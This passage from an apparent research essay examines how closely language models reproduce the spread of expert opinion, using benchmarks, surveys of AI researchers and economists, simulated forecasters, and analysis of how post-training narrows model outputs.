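Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a larger test with real papers, reported in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*. They gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with a few abstracts from the medical literature. The models had to classify the findings as compatible, conflicting only on the surface because the studies were done under different conditions, conflicting in substance, or not answering the question. The models wrongly classified 35% of the substantive conflicts as surface ones, and 30% of the surface conflicts as compatible. A model that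 makes the first mistake would report one position with qualifications where there are two.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the models for answers. On substantive conflicts, the models' main conclusions matched the reviewers' between 4% and 34% of the time, even when Zhang and colleagues told them what kind of conflict it was. An automated analysis of 5,376 failed responses attributed 69% of the failures to the model not committing to a conclusion.

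Whether that last result counts as a failure depends on the standard used. Under Overton pluralism, a response can present both findings without choosing between them. But the reviewers kept only conflicts where one conclusion clearly had better support, for instance from a randomized trial rather than a preliminary experiment. Giving such findings equal standing is a mild form of false balance. The better response includes both and says which has stronger evidence.

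Models can also miss contradictions within a single paper. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts found contradictions in 13 instances. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of these, in one instance. They also found some contradictions that the human evaluator had missed.

### A coverage test for research questions

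The central idea of OvertonBench would work well for research. The people who hold a position are usually the best judges of whether a response states it fairly. Someone who expects method M to fail can tell immediately if a response gives a weak version of the argument, while a specialist who favors A may not notice. A test for research questions could work like this:

1. Choose 20 open questions from several fields, with help from specialists who disagree about them.
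2. Draw up the positions on each question from the literature and from nominations by specialists, and include any position that they consider worth investigating.
3. Give each model the same neutrally worded question and the same length limit, since padding can raise coverage.
4. Have five proponents of each position rate every response from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote it. As in OvertonBench, an average of 4 counts as coverage.
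5. Have a separate panel check each response for positions that aren't worth investigating. This gives the validity score.

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* how the second step might start. They used software to sort the abstracts of nearly 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity into topics, which experts then refined into nine competing explanations of how superconductors work. A few had little support in the literature, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them wrong. But because their method kept only the most cited tenth of each year's papers, a neglected position could disappear before any expert saw it. Nominations from specialists could partly fix this.

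The fifth step also has a precedent in *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on proposed US regulations. It measures the share of points in real comments that a model reproduces, and the share of the model's points that match a point in a real comment.

At least one response should come from a person, such as an expert who has written a review article on the question. Otherwise nobody will know what score is achievable. If proponents give the expert 0.7 for coverage, a model that scores 0.6 is doing quite well.

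The cost would be moderate. With four positions per question, the ratings would need 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 sessions. If each takes an hour, the total is 780 hours, including 200 for drawing up the positions and 180 for the validity panels. At $150 an hour, that comes to $117,000, plus the organizers' time. If OvertonBench's sessions had also lasted an hour, paying its 1,208 participants would have cost less than $16,000.

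Finding the raters would be harder than paying them. Only 3 of the 100 specialists on method M hold position D, so D can't have five raters. With three, a single person can decide the result. If two give a response 5 and the third gives it 2, the average is 4 and D counts as covered, but if the third gives it 1, D doesn't count as covered. These three people would also have to rate a new set of responses whenever someone wanted to test a new model.

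A language model could stand in for the raters between rounds, but the evidence is mixed. In OvertonBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions ranked the models in nearly the same order as people's ratings did (a rank correlation of 0.88). On individual ratings, its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for using the person's average rating of the other responses. Its predictions also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage score 0.10 too high, when the gap between the best and worst models was only 0.14. On a research question, the position that a response leaves out might be absent from the judging model's training data.

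Even a well-run test would find only positions that already have proponents. Those proponents might mark responses down in the hope of getting more space for their position, or be impossible to please. The choice of questions also matters, because questions that experts write can lean towards established knowledge, as *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) notes about a benchmark on nuclear fusion.

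The ratings also wouldn't detect false balance, because proponents of a rare position have no reason to object to equal space. The organizers could catch it by showing each response to people outside the field and asking them to guess how many specialists hold each position. This would be cheap, since these readers, unlike the raters, don't need to know the subject.

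## Which researchers should the distribution be taken from?

Before a model can match what researchers think about method M, someone has to decide which researchers make up the group g in the formula for distributional pluralism.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to October 14, 2026. They sort reference populations into whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups that share attributes such as age or religion. They record 18 tests of distributional pluralism, counting a paper once for each kind of population it tested. Ten tests are against countries, five against subgroups and three against whole populations. None of the 70 works, as they code them, uses a community of researchers as a reference population. The closest are a method that adapts models to online communities and a healthcare framework that distinguishes viewpoints by role. Wu and Bodhwani leave communities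 and roles out of their main classification and warn against treating either as an ordinary demographic group.

A survey of researchers' views could go out of date quickly, because one good experiment could change most specialists' minds about a method within a week, whereas a survey of voters' values may stay roughly accurate for years. Economists have a standing panel that answers questions about their field, but most fields have nothing like it, so someone has to decide which researchers to include and then find out what they think.

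### Ways to define the group

| Group | Who it would include for method M | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in the area | Anyone with two recent papers on language models | Most have never studied honesty training, and company researchers who don't publish are missing |
| Specialists on the exact question | People who have worked on honesty training | They chose the subject, often because they saw a problem in it or invented a method |
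| Conference attendees | Everyone at a workshop on honest AI | They share the organizers' interests and can afford the trip |
| Forum members | Whoever answers a post on an alignment forum | They have read the same posts, and some aren't researchers |
| Invited panel | People whom the organizers consider experts | The organizers' views and contacts |

Several of these biases arise because people join a group for reasons connected to the question. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 of attendees of two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. One conference was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and its participants were committed to the view that the field should return to that goal. Someone who thought AGI was centuries away would have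 had little reason to attend.

Entry requirements can have the same effect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), almost all of the 272 experts had at least two years' professional experience working on AI risk. That requirement is reasonable for people ranking risks, but it excludes anyone who looked into the subject and decided it wasn't worth two years of work.

### Removing the generalists

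Suppose that 40 of the 100 specialists on method M turn out to be generalists who know language models well but have never worked on honesty training. All 40 chose A, the prediction that the method will work as it stands. The remaining 60 split 15, 30, 12 and 3 across the four answers.

| Position | All 100 | The 60 who have worked on honesty training |
|---|---|---|
| A: works as it stands | 55% | 25% |
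| B: works only with changes | 30% | 50% |
| C: fails | 12% | 20% |
| D: works better than now | 3% | 5% |

B is now twice as popular as A, though nobody has changed their mind. If a position needs 5% support to count as reasonable, D now qualifies. The total variation distance between the two columns is 0.30. A model that exactly matched the 100 would therefore be almost as far from the 60 as the lopsided model, which never predicted failure, was from the 100.

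Taking the distribution from only the 60 would make sense if the generalists have just heard that M works today and assume that it will keep working, because their 40 votes would then amount to one guess. But the 60 are a selected group. A researcher convinced that M will work as it stands has little reason to work on honesty training, so some of the people who would have chosen A have probably gone to work on something else. The generalists might also know more about how language models change as they become more capable, which is half of the question.

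Asking the generalists for their reasons is one way to find out how much they know about M. If most of them can't name a single result about it, their answers contain little information about M.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

Real surveys have the same problems. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers which of 105 areas of AI reliability and security research deserve funding. It invited 515 people, mainly people who had written key papers in each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). Multiplying the two averages gave each area's "promise" score.

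The top area was research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, with a score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. The 5.00 is its average importance rating, which came from only three people. If a fourth had given it a 3, the average would have dropped to 4.5 and the score to about 19.1, moving the area from first place to a tie for fourth. None of the top five areas had more than nine ratings. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional for this reason.

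Respondents rated only areas they knew, which keeps out uninformed opinions but means that people mostly judged the kind of work they had chosen to do. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal, but I think it is a weak one, because few researchers would say that their own specialty is unimportant or hopeless.

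For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a broader group by emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of these, 111 responded. The table gives their average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
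| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On the first three statements, academics and industry researchers are fairly close to each other and far from the safety researchers. So "AI experts are divided on whether the risks are overstated" and "AI safety experts reject the idea that the risks are overstated" are both fair summaries of the same survey.

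Field counts ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program where Field worked. The averages in their column are only possible if seven of them answered these statements; an average over all ten would have just one decimal place. Seven people, mostly from one program, are a poor sample of safety researchers, although the gap is so large that a better sample would probably show it too.

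Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of it, and those least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case the unworried are underinformed. Or people who find the arguments weak may stop reading about them. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for whose opinions to count.

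The choice of group can reverse the direction of the result. In 2026 CaML, an organization that works to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, compared a panel of 14 researchers with a public poll on the Effective Altruism Forum. The poll received 1,444 votes across 15 questions. One statement was that extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important than extra work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the forum averaged −1.2 and the panel +1.2.

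A commenter complained that the panel over-represented one school of thought. By the commenter's count, about five of the 14 panelists worked primarily on animal welfare or digital sentience, one worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually focused on suffering. That is about half the panel, and the share of core alignment researchers who work on these subjects is clearly smaller. CaML agreed that the criticism was fair and offered to note it at the top of the post, but added that it helps to include people who have thought deeply about the topic.

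Both sides have a point, and the 60 specialists on method M posed the same dilemma. Most of the people who know the most about s-risks have already decided that s-risks matter. A panel without them would have known less about the question, but a panel made up largely of them was likely to favor their own cause. The bigger problem was calling the panel "14 alignment researchers", which readers would take to mean a cross-section of the field. Calling it "14 researchers, most of whom focus on s-risks" would have avoided that.

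The panel was also too small to show which way a larger group would lean. Its answers to this statement had a standard deviation of 3.2, so even if CaML had drawn the 14 panelists at random from a larger group, that group's average could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +3.

### Whether a field knows its own opinions

Surveys are slow, so it would be convenient if a few well-connected researchers could estimate what their colleagues think. Two older surveys tested how well researchers do this.

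For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. Respondents said whether they agreed with statements about controversial issues, then predicted what percentage of respondents would agree. Their predictions were often wrong. A large majority rejected the claim that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but respondents greatly overestimated its popularity. They also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks and underestimated support for ideas from linguistics and neighboring fields.

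Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers misjudge what others in their field believe partly because they talk mostly to people like themselves, and because prominent or controversial voices get more attention. A young researcher might then avoid a topic in the belief that reviewers look down on it, when most of them would welcome it. An assistant that repeated researchers' false impressions of their field would make this problem worse.

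Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop did something similar in a survey of about 125 alignment researchers for the company AE Studio (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). The respondents predicted very accurately how promising their colleagues found different research directions, with evaluations and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) at the top and theoretical work at the bottom.

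Respondents were worse at predicting the community's views on other questions. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. They also thought the community would see progress in AI capabilities and alignment research as incompatible, but most respondents did not. They overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence above other qualities.

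Alignment researchers weren't generally better than NLP researchers at estimating what others in their field think. One possible explanation is that people can see which research directions are popular from papers, job advertisements and grants, but have to rely on whoever talks most about timelines to judge opinions about them.

Another possible explanation for the AE Studio result is that the sample didn't represent the alignment community. Respondents predicted the views of the whole community, but Berg and colleagues checked the predictions against the answers of people who had responded to a post on the forum LessWrong. If researchers who expected AGI soon were too busy to fill in the form, the predictions about timelines might have been accurate for the community even though they didn't match the sample. Michael and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking for predictions about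 the survey's own respondents.

Both surveys are out of date. The first came before ChatGPT, and AI has changed too much since the second for its numbers to describe alignment researchers today. But there is no obvious reason why researchers would have become much better at guessing one another's opinions, so a claim that "most researchers in the field believe X" is weak evidence about what they believe unless the writer has counted.

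### Silence, small samples and shared employers

With 53 responses, a position that 55% of people hold has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. More responses would reduce this margin, but they wouldn't correct the bias if the people who respond hold different views from those who don't.

For example, suppose someone invites 1,000 specialists on method M, who split 55/30/12/3 as before. Only 10% of groups A, B and D reply, but 30% of group C do, because they expect M to fail and are worried about it. The replies number 55 for A, 30 for B, 36 for C and 3 for D. C's share appears to be 29% instead of 12%, and nothing in the replies would reveal the mistake. The overall response rate is about 12%, slightly higher than in O'Brien's or Field's survey.

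Defining the population clearly makes some of the bias visible. Michael and colleagues defined theirs as everyone with at least two papers in the field's main venues over three years, so they could count its members (6,323) and calculate that their 327 eligible respondents were about 5% of them. They could also compare respondents with the membership of the field's main association, where 35% were from the United States and 9% from China. Among respondents, the figures were 58% and 3%. Giving Chinese respondents more weight could correct for this, but there were only about ten of them, and each would have to count three times. The correction would also assume that those ten think like the Chinese researchers who didn't respond. Nobody can make such a comparison for alignment researchers recruited through a forum post, because there is no membership list.

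The distribution also depends on where the researchers work. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries. Respondents in industry and universities differed on questions that affect their employers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of those in industry thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics sided with the public.

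For method M, suppose that 12 of the 15 honesty specialists who chose A work for the company that invented M. Without them, A's share falls from 25% to 3 out of 48, or about 6%. These 12 have an interest in M's success and may not feel free to criticize it, but they may also have seen experiments that nobody else has. Removing them would lose that knowledge, so it would be better to keep them and mention where they work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had the opposite imbalance. Only nine of its experts, 4% of those who gave an employer, came from companies that build the most advanced models, so the people most likely to have used unreleased systems were nearly absent.

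### Weighting by expertise

Removing the 40 generalists gives them a weight of zero. A less drastic option is to count each honesty specialist three times and each generalist once:

A = (3 × 15 + 40) / (3 × 60 + 40) = 85/220 ≈ 39%

B comes to 41%, C to 16% and D to 4%. A leads B only if one specialist counts for fewer than about 2.7 generalists, and it seems hard to justify a weight of 3 over 2.5.

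The available measures of expertise are not very good. Citations favor older researchers and popular topics, and self-ratings favor confident people. The best measure would probably be a record of correct predictions on similar questions, but nobody has such a record for how honesty training works on future models. A simpler option is to let people say that they don't know. If 25 of the 40 generalists did so, A and B would tie at 40% each among the remaining 75 people, and nobody would have to choose a weight. CaML notes that its polls couldn't distinguish people who were unsure from people with a considered view in the middle.

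Weighting whole groups equally has a different problem, which is that the result depends on how one draws the groups, as Wu and Bodhwani point out about equal weights in general. In Field's survey, the average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.13, just above neutral. If safety researchers, academics and industry researchers each counted for a third, the average would be 2.80, just below neutral. If Field had split academics into students and professors, and both had answered alike, weighting the four groups equally would have given 2.92.

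Weighting also changes what the number means. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to state whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately transforming it. The unweighted 55% describes what 100 people think, but the weighted 39% doesn't describe the views of any group. It also isn't the probability that M will work, since the specialists may all be relying on the same few experiments.

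For these reasons I would usually report the groups separately, without weighting them. An assistant could tell the user that of 60 people who have worked on honesty training, 15 expect M to work as it stands, 30 expect it to need changes, 12 expect it to fail and 3 expect it to improve. It could then add that all 40 of the other language model researchers expect M to work as it stands. The user can decide how much weight to give the generalists' opinion.

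Separate figures also make some errors easier to catch. Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can match a total while being wrong about every group within it. If a model gave 55/30/12/3 for both the specialists and the generalists, its distance would be 0 from the combined 100, but 0.30 from the specialists and 0.45 from the generalists. A model that samples one position per conversation can't show the user separate figures, so its developer has to pick a single group in advance.

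## How closely do language models reproduce the spread of expert opinion?

Since 2011 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago has asked panels of leading economists whether they agree with statements about subjects such as trade, taxes and financial regulation. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compares the economists' answers with those of 15 language models from five companies. The data cover 885 statements and 45,983 responses from 179 economists.

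Each model had to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give a brief reason, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45% (Grok 4.1) and 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. All but Grok 4.1 chose that answer or one next to it at least 85% of the time.

### Matching the most common answer

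These match rates don't measure distributional pluralism. Gürdal and Torul used a single prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. Each model gave one answer per proposition, so there was no spread to compare with the panel's.

A model could do very well on one measure and badly on the other. Excluding abstentions, about 52% of the economists' responses were the most common answer to the question. A model that always gave that answer would have a perfect match rate, but its average total variation distance from the panel would be about 0.48. Sampling perfectly from the panel's distribution would reduce that distance to 0, but the model would then match the most common answer only about 52% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models did.

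The study does show how often the models used each answer across all the propositions. The published percentages for economists include 17.9% who abstained or had no opinion, an option the models didn't have, so the table also gives the percentages excluding those economists.

| Answer | Economists, as published | Economists, without abstentions | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.1 |
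|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% | 32.9% | 0.7% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% | 15.9% | 43.7% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 7.0% |
| Distance from economists without abstentions | | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The correction makes some of the differences smaller. With it, the models chose "agree" about 1.5 times as often as the economists did, compared with nearly twice as often in the published figures. But "strongly agree" is still almost absent from the models' answers, though it makes up about a sixth of the economists'.

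The distances in the last row probably understate how far the models are from expert opinion. When a model agrees too much with one proposition and too little with another, the errors cancel in the total, so the typical distance on a single proposition could be much larger.

Gürdal and Torul suspect that post-training taught the models to avoid strong labels. To test this, they compared the wording of each model's reasons with sample justifications for each of the five answers. This measure assigned 22% of the weight to "strongly agree". But it also assigned 14% to "strongly disagree", nearly four times the economists' rate, and the match with the economists' most common answer fell to between 28% and 38%. Measures of text similarity often fail to distinguish a claim from its denial, so some of the weight on strong answers may be noise.

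### Questions on which economists disagree

The models made larger errors when the economists' answers were more spread out and when more economists chose "uncertain". Errors also seemed to grow over the years, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for the economists' disagreement. They conclude that the models fail on contested questions rather than on recent ones.

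This would be a problem for open research questions, which are contested by definition, but it is partly a result of the scoring. If 40% of economists give one answer and 35% give another, a model that gives the second counts as wrong. Pairs of economists also matched less often on more contested propositions, giving the same answer 47% of the time on the least contested third and 31% of the time on the most contested third.

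The agreement among models is harder to explain away. Pairs of models gave the same answer 80% of the time on the least contested third of questions and 61% of the time on the most contested third. Overall agreement was similar for models from the same company (71%) and from different companies (69%). Running the models at temperature 0 removes some variation, so they might agree a little less in ordinary use. Even so, a researcher who asks several companies' assistants about an open question will probably hear much less disagreement than from the same number of experts.

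The models were also more confident than the economists, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5.8. Grok 4.1 averaged 8.4 despite having the lowest match rate. On some groups of contested questions, mainly in finance and macroeconomics, the models matched the most common answer less than 40% of the time while their confidence stayed high. When economists disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most, while Grok 4.1's confidence barely changed.

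Of the 15 models, 13 had better overall calibration than the economists. But Gürdal and Torul count an answer as correct if it matches the most common one, so an economist who is sure of a minority view looks overconfident even if that view is true. They acknowledge that this standard does not distinguish agreeing with the majority from being right.

All 15 models were less likely to match the views of economists who reported more confidence, by an average of 1.9 percentage points for each extra point of confidence. Gürdal and Torul think this is because the most confident economists often hold minority views. If the same is true of specialists on method M, the models are especially likely to miss the view of a specialist who is sure the method will fail.

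### Which economists the models resemble

On the same proposition, 13 of the 15 models were significantly more likely to match a Nobel laureate than an ordinary panelist. The estimated differences ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Thirteen models also matched economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to be market-oriented, more often than economists outside the main schools. Many models also matched economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, who tend to support more government intervention, at a higher rate than those outside the main schools, but the increase was larger for the market-oriented group in ten of the 15 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was 3.8 points for the market-oriented group and 1.9 points for the Harvard, MIT and Berkeley group, while GPT-5.2 showed no real difference.

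The models' reasons leaned the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate several well-known economists, then looked at 346 propositions on which its versions of Daron Acemoglu and the more market-oriented John Cochrane clearly disagreed. Fourteen of the 15 models were closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. An imitation is a poor substitute for the economist, but the conflict between the two results is a good reason not to call these models simply right-wing or left-wing. All 15 also matched the US panel more often than the European one, so how well they fit expert opinion depends on which panel they are compared with.

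Some of the models' apparent skill may come from training data that discussed the questions. Gürdal and Torul tested this on two older models by checking whether errors jumped on propositions published after the training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no detectable change. Two models are too few to show which result is typical, and companies have since released stronger models than any in the study.

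### Simulated forecasters

A model can also take the role of many different experts in turn, and researchers can compare the spread of its answers with the spread among real experts. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, did this for the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They gave GPT-4o 2,368 short descriptions of people with expertise in economics and had it answer 50 quarterly rounds of the survey as each of them. The typical simulated forecast was about as accurate as the typical human one, but the simulated forecasters hardly disagreed with one another.

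*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found a much milder result. It simulated company finance chiefs who rated their optimism from 0 to 100 over 93 quarters. The table compares the standard deviations of the answers, which measure how far the answers spread around their average.

| Question | Real experts | Simulated experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area inflation this year (percentage points) | 0.164 | 0.030 | 0.18 |
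| Euro area unemployment this year (percentage points) | 0.194 | 0.047 | 0.24 |
| Euro area unemployment in the long term (percentage points) | 0.582 | 0.024 | 0.04 |
| Finance chiefs' optimism (points out of 100) | 16.5 | 12.3 | 0.75 |

The unemployment forecasts are the most worrying. Human forecasters disagreed three times as much about the long term as about the current year, which makes sense because the long term is harder to predict. The simulated forecasters disagreed only half as much, so their spread was least realistic for the long-term forecasts, where the question was most open.

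The design probably explains part of this. All the simulated forecasters received the same economic data and the same central bank press release. Iadisernia and Camassa also removed descriptions of people with a stated opinion, such as an economist optimistic about growth, and those people are the most likely to make unusual forecasts. But the descriptions that remained made no measurable difference to accuracy, so writing more would probably not have helped.

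Within a typical quarter, the simulated finance chiefs disagreed about 25% less than the real ones. Pooling the answers from all quarters hides most of this gap, because the simulated average varied more from quarter to quarter than the real one. The pooled standard deviation was 17.6 for the real answers and 16.2 for the simulated ones.

Models may reproduce the spread of opinion better when given better information about each person. Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, gave a model economic data and hand-collected characteristics of real American forecasters. The simulated forecasts resembled the human ones and were often more accurate at medium and long horizons. *CFOs Meet LLMs* points out that this study couldn't use each forecaster's own past answers because the survey is anonymous. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic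 Expectations using LLM Agents*, built more elaborate simulated people for three other experiments on economic expectations. The simulated people did better than plain prompts but still gave more uniform answers than humans.

Forecasting accurately and reproducing the spread of expert opinion are different goals. A central bank that only wants a good inflation forecast may not mind if 2,368 simulated economists agree, but someone who wants to know what economists think would wrongly conclude that the matter is nearly settled.

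### Simulated physicists, philosophers and security experts

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) examines a disagreement among researchers over whether science describes the world as it is or only provides useful tools for prediction. In an earlier survey, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera gave GPT-3.5-turbo a short profile of each person and had it rate the same statements.

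The average ratings differed by only about 8 points for physicists and 9 for philosophers. But the standard deviation of the human ratings was larger by about 15 points for physicists and 12 for philosophers. Human ratings were often spread across the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the simulated ones formed a hump around their average. An assistant with this problem could report a field's average opinion accurately and still give the impression that nobody holds a strong view. (GPT-3.5-turbo is a very old model, so the exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest.)

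The evidence about security experts is more mixed. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, simulated people who monitor organizations' computer networks for attacks. They ran three tests:

1. Six models each imitated six real experts, ten times over. Different models rarely gave the same answers as one another, and they matched the real experts just as poorly.
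2. The models estimated the results of an earlier study of 20 practitioners. The overall shape was similar to the real one, but the models gave too much weight to answers that few practitioners chose.
3. The models estimated the results of annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. They matched the real percentages poorly in every year and didn't track how practice had changed.

Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that simulated experts' opinions are too uniform. Their best evidence is a qualitative comparison in which real experts gave conflicting answers that reflected their own workplaces, while simulated ones drifted towards generic best practice. The numbers from the first two tests fit this conclusion less well because the failures they show, low agreement between models and too much weight on rare answers, aren't forms of excessive agreement.

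### Why post-training narrows a model's answers

A language model's initial training, or pretraining, rewards it for getting frequencies right. The model assigns a probability q(y) to each possible continuation y of a text, and training reduces its average loss:

loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

where p(y) is how often each continuation really occurs. The loss is lowest when q equals p. If 12% of the texts about method M predict failure, the model does best by giving that prediction a probability of 12%.

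Post-training often rewards the model for responses that people prefer, which can have a very different effect. Suppose that each of the 100 specialists rewards only their own position, so that A earns 0.55 on average, B earns 0.30, C earns 0.12 and D earns 0.03. The model earns the most by always answering A. Developers usually limit this by penalizing the model for moving away from its pretrained version. With a common form of penalty, the best strategy is

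q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the average reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty. If the pretrained model matches the specialists and β is 0.1, the probabilities after training are about 95.4% for A, 4.3% for B, 0.3% for C and 0.03% for D. The prediction of failure drops from about one answer in eight to one in 350, though no specialist has changed their mind. A stronger penalty would preserve more of the spread but also more of the behavior that developers want to change.

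Real post-training is more complicated than this example, and the cause of the narrowing is not fully settled. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for examples in the prompt to override, that it may rely too much on tasks with a single right answer, or that models may overfit to particular benchmarks.

They also offer a remedy, which works as follows:

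1. They collect more than 90 tasks with varied outputs, such as people's answers to opinion surveys, poems in a given format and draws from random number generators.
2. Each training example contains a description of the task, which they sometimes leave out, followed by many outputs from the same source in random order.
3. Starting from a pretrained model, they train it to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. They apply the loss only to the outputs.

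When the model has seen only the description, any output that fits it could come next, so the model predicts best when its probabilities match the distribution of real outputs. It can adjust those probabilities after seeing some of the outputs.

Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using seven datasets kept out of training. The table gives averages for the pretrained models, the ordinary post-trained versions and the ones trained with Spectrum Tuning. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation, is 0 for a perfect match. The last row comes from separate tasks with many correct answers, on which each model made 100 attempts.

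| | Pretrained | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct correct answers in 100 attempts | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |

Ordinary post-training increased the distance in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained model in ten, about equally well in ten and worse in one. Pretrained models give few distinct correct answers because they often fail to follow the description. Post-trained models also give few, because they usually answer correctly but keep repeating the same answer.

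Models made with this method generally did worse than ordinary post-trained models on standard tests of ability, and in open-ended chat they often ignored specific requests such as a word limit. A company could keep a separate model for questions about the spread of opinion, but outsiders can't easily make one from a proprietary system because companies often restrict access to the pretrained version.

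It's also unclear how much this would help with open research questions, because none of the seven datasets contained expert opinions on one. The spread of opinion in a pretrained model comes from its training text, and some people write much more than others. If the inventors of method M wrote half the papers about it, their view would make up about half of the training text about M, even if they were only five of the 100 specialists. Undoing the effects of post-training would bring back this bias along with the spread.

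### Two warnings from surveys of the public

Researchers have studied simulated respondents much more thoroughly for public opinion than for expert opinion. One lesson is that a change that improves predictions about individuals can make the predicted distribution less accurate. Suppose someone guesses each specialist's answer about method M, knowing nothing about the specialists. Always guessing A is right for 55 of the 100, but the guesses contain no disagreement. Guessing at random in the proportions 55/30/12/3 gives the right distribution on average, but is right for only about 41 specialists (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.12² + 0.03² ≈ 0.41).

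In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict the views of 340 Americans on two questions about vaccines, using facts such as age, education and political party. When Huang and Lee made the prompt more formal, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions about confidence in federal oversight agreed better with individuals' answers, but the predicted distribution moved further from the real one. This was an exception, as 15 of the 17 clear changes in distributional fit across their main comparisons were improvements. They would have missed it if they had checked only individual predictions.

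Simulated opinion was not always too narrow. Only 4% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34% and GPT-5.4-mini predicted 0%. All three models almost never chose the neutral answer on safety, which 26% of respondents gave. The same error in a research field would misrepresent specialists with no view on method M as supporters or opponents.

Adding more models is a poor substitute for asking people. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's estimate of a survey result by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate one. On 961 questions from older surveys, 16 models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. All 16 together would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated, but they were worth 25, barely more than the best model alone. On polls conducted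 after the models' training, the best model was worth 49 respondents and the whole group was worth 50.

Agreement between models did not guarantee accuracy. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the next best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

If a model were as accurate as a survey of 23 respondents on the question about method M, its typical error would be about 8 percentage points per position. It could easily estimate the share of specialists who expect failure at 4% or 20% instead of 12%. The error may be even larger, because Bang and colleagues tested opinions of the general public, and far more data has been published on those than on specialists' opinions.

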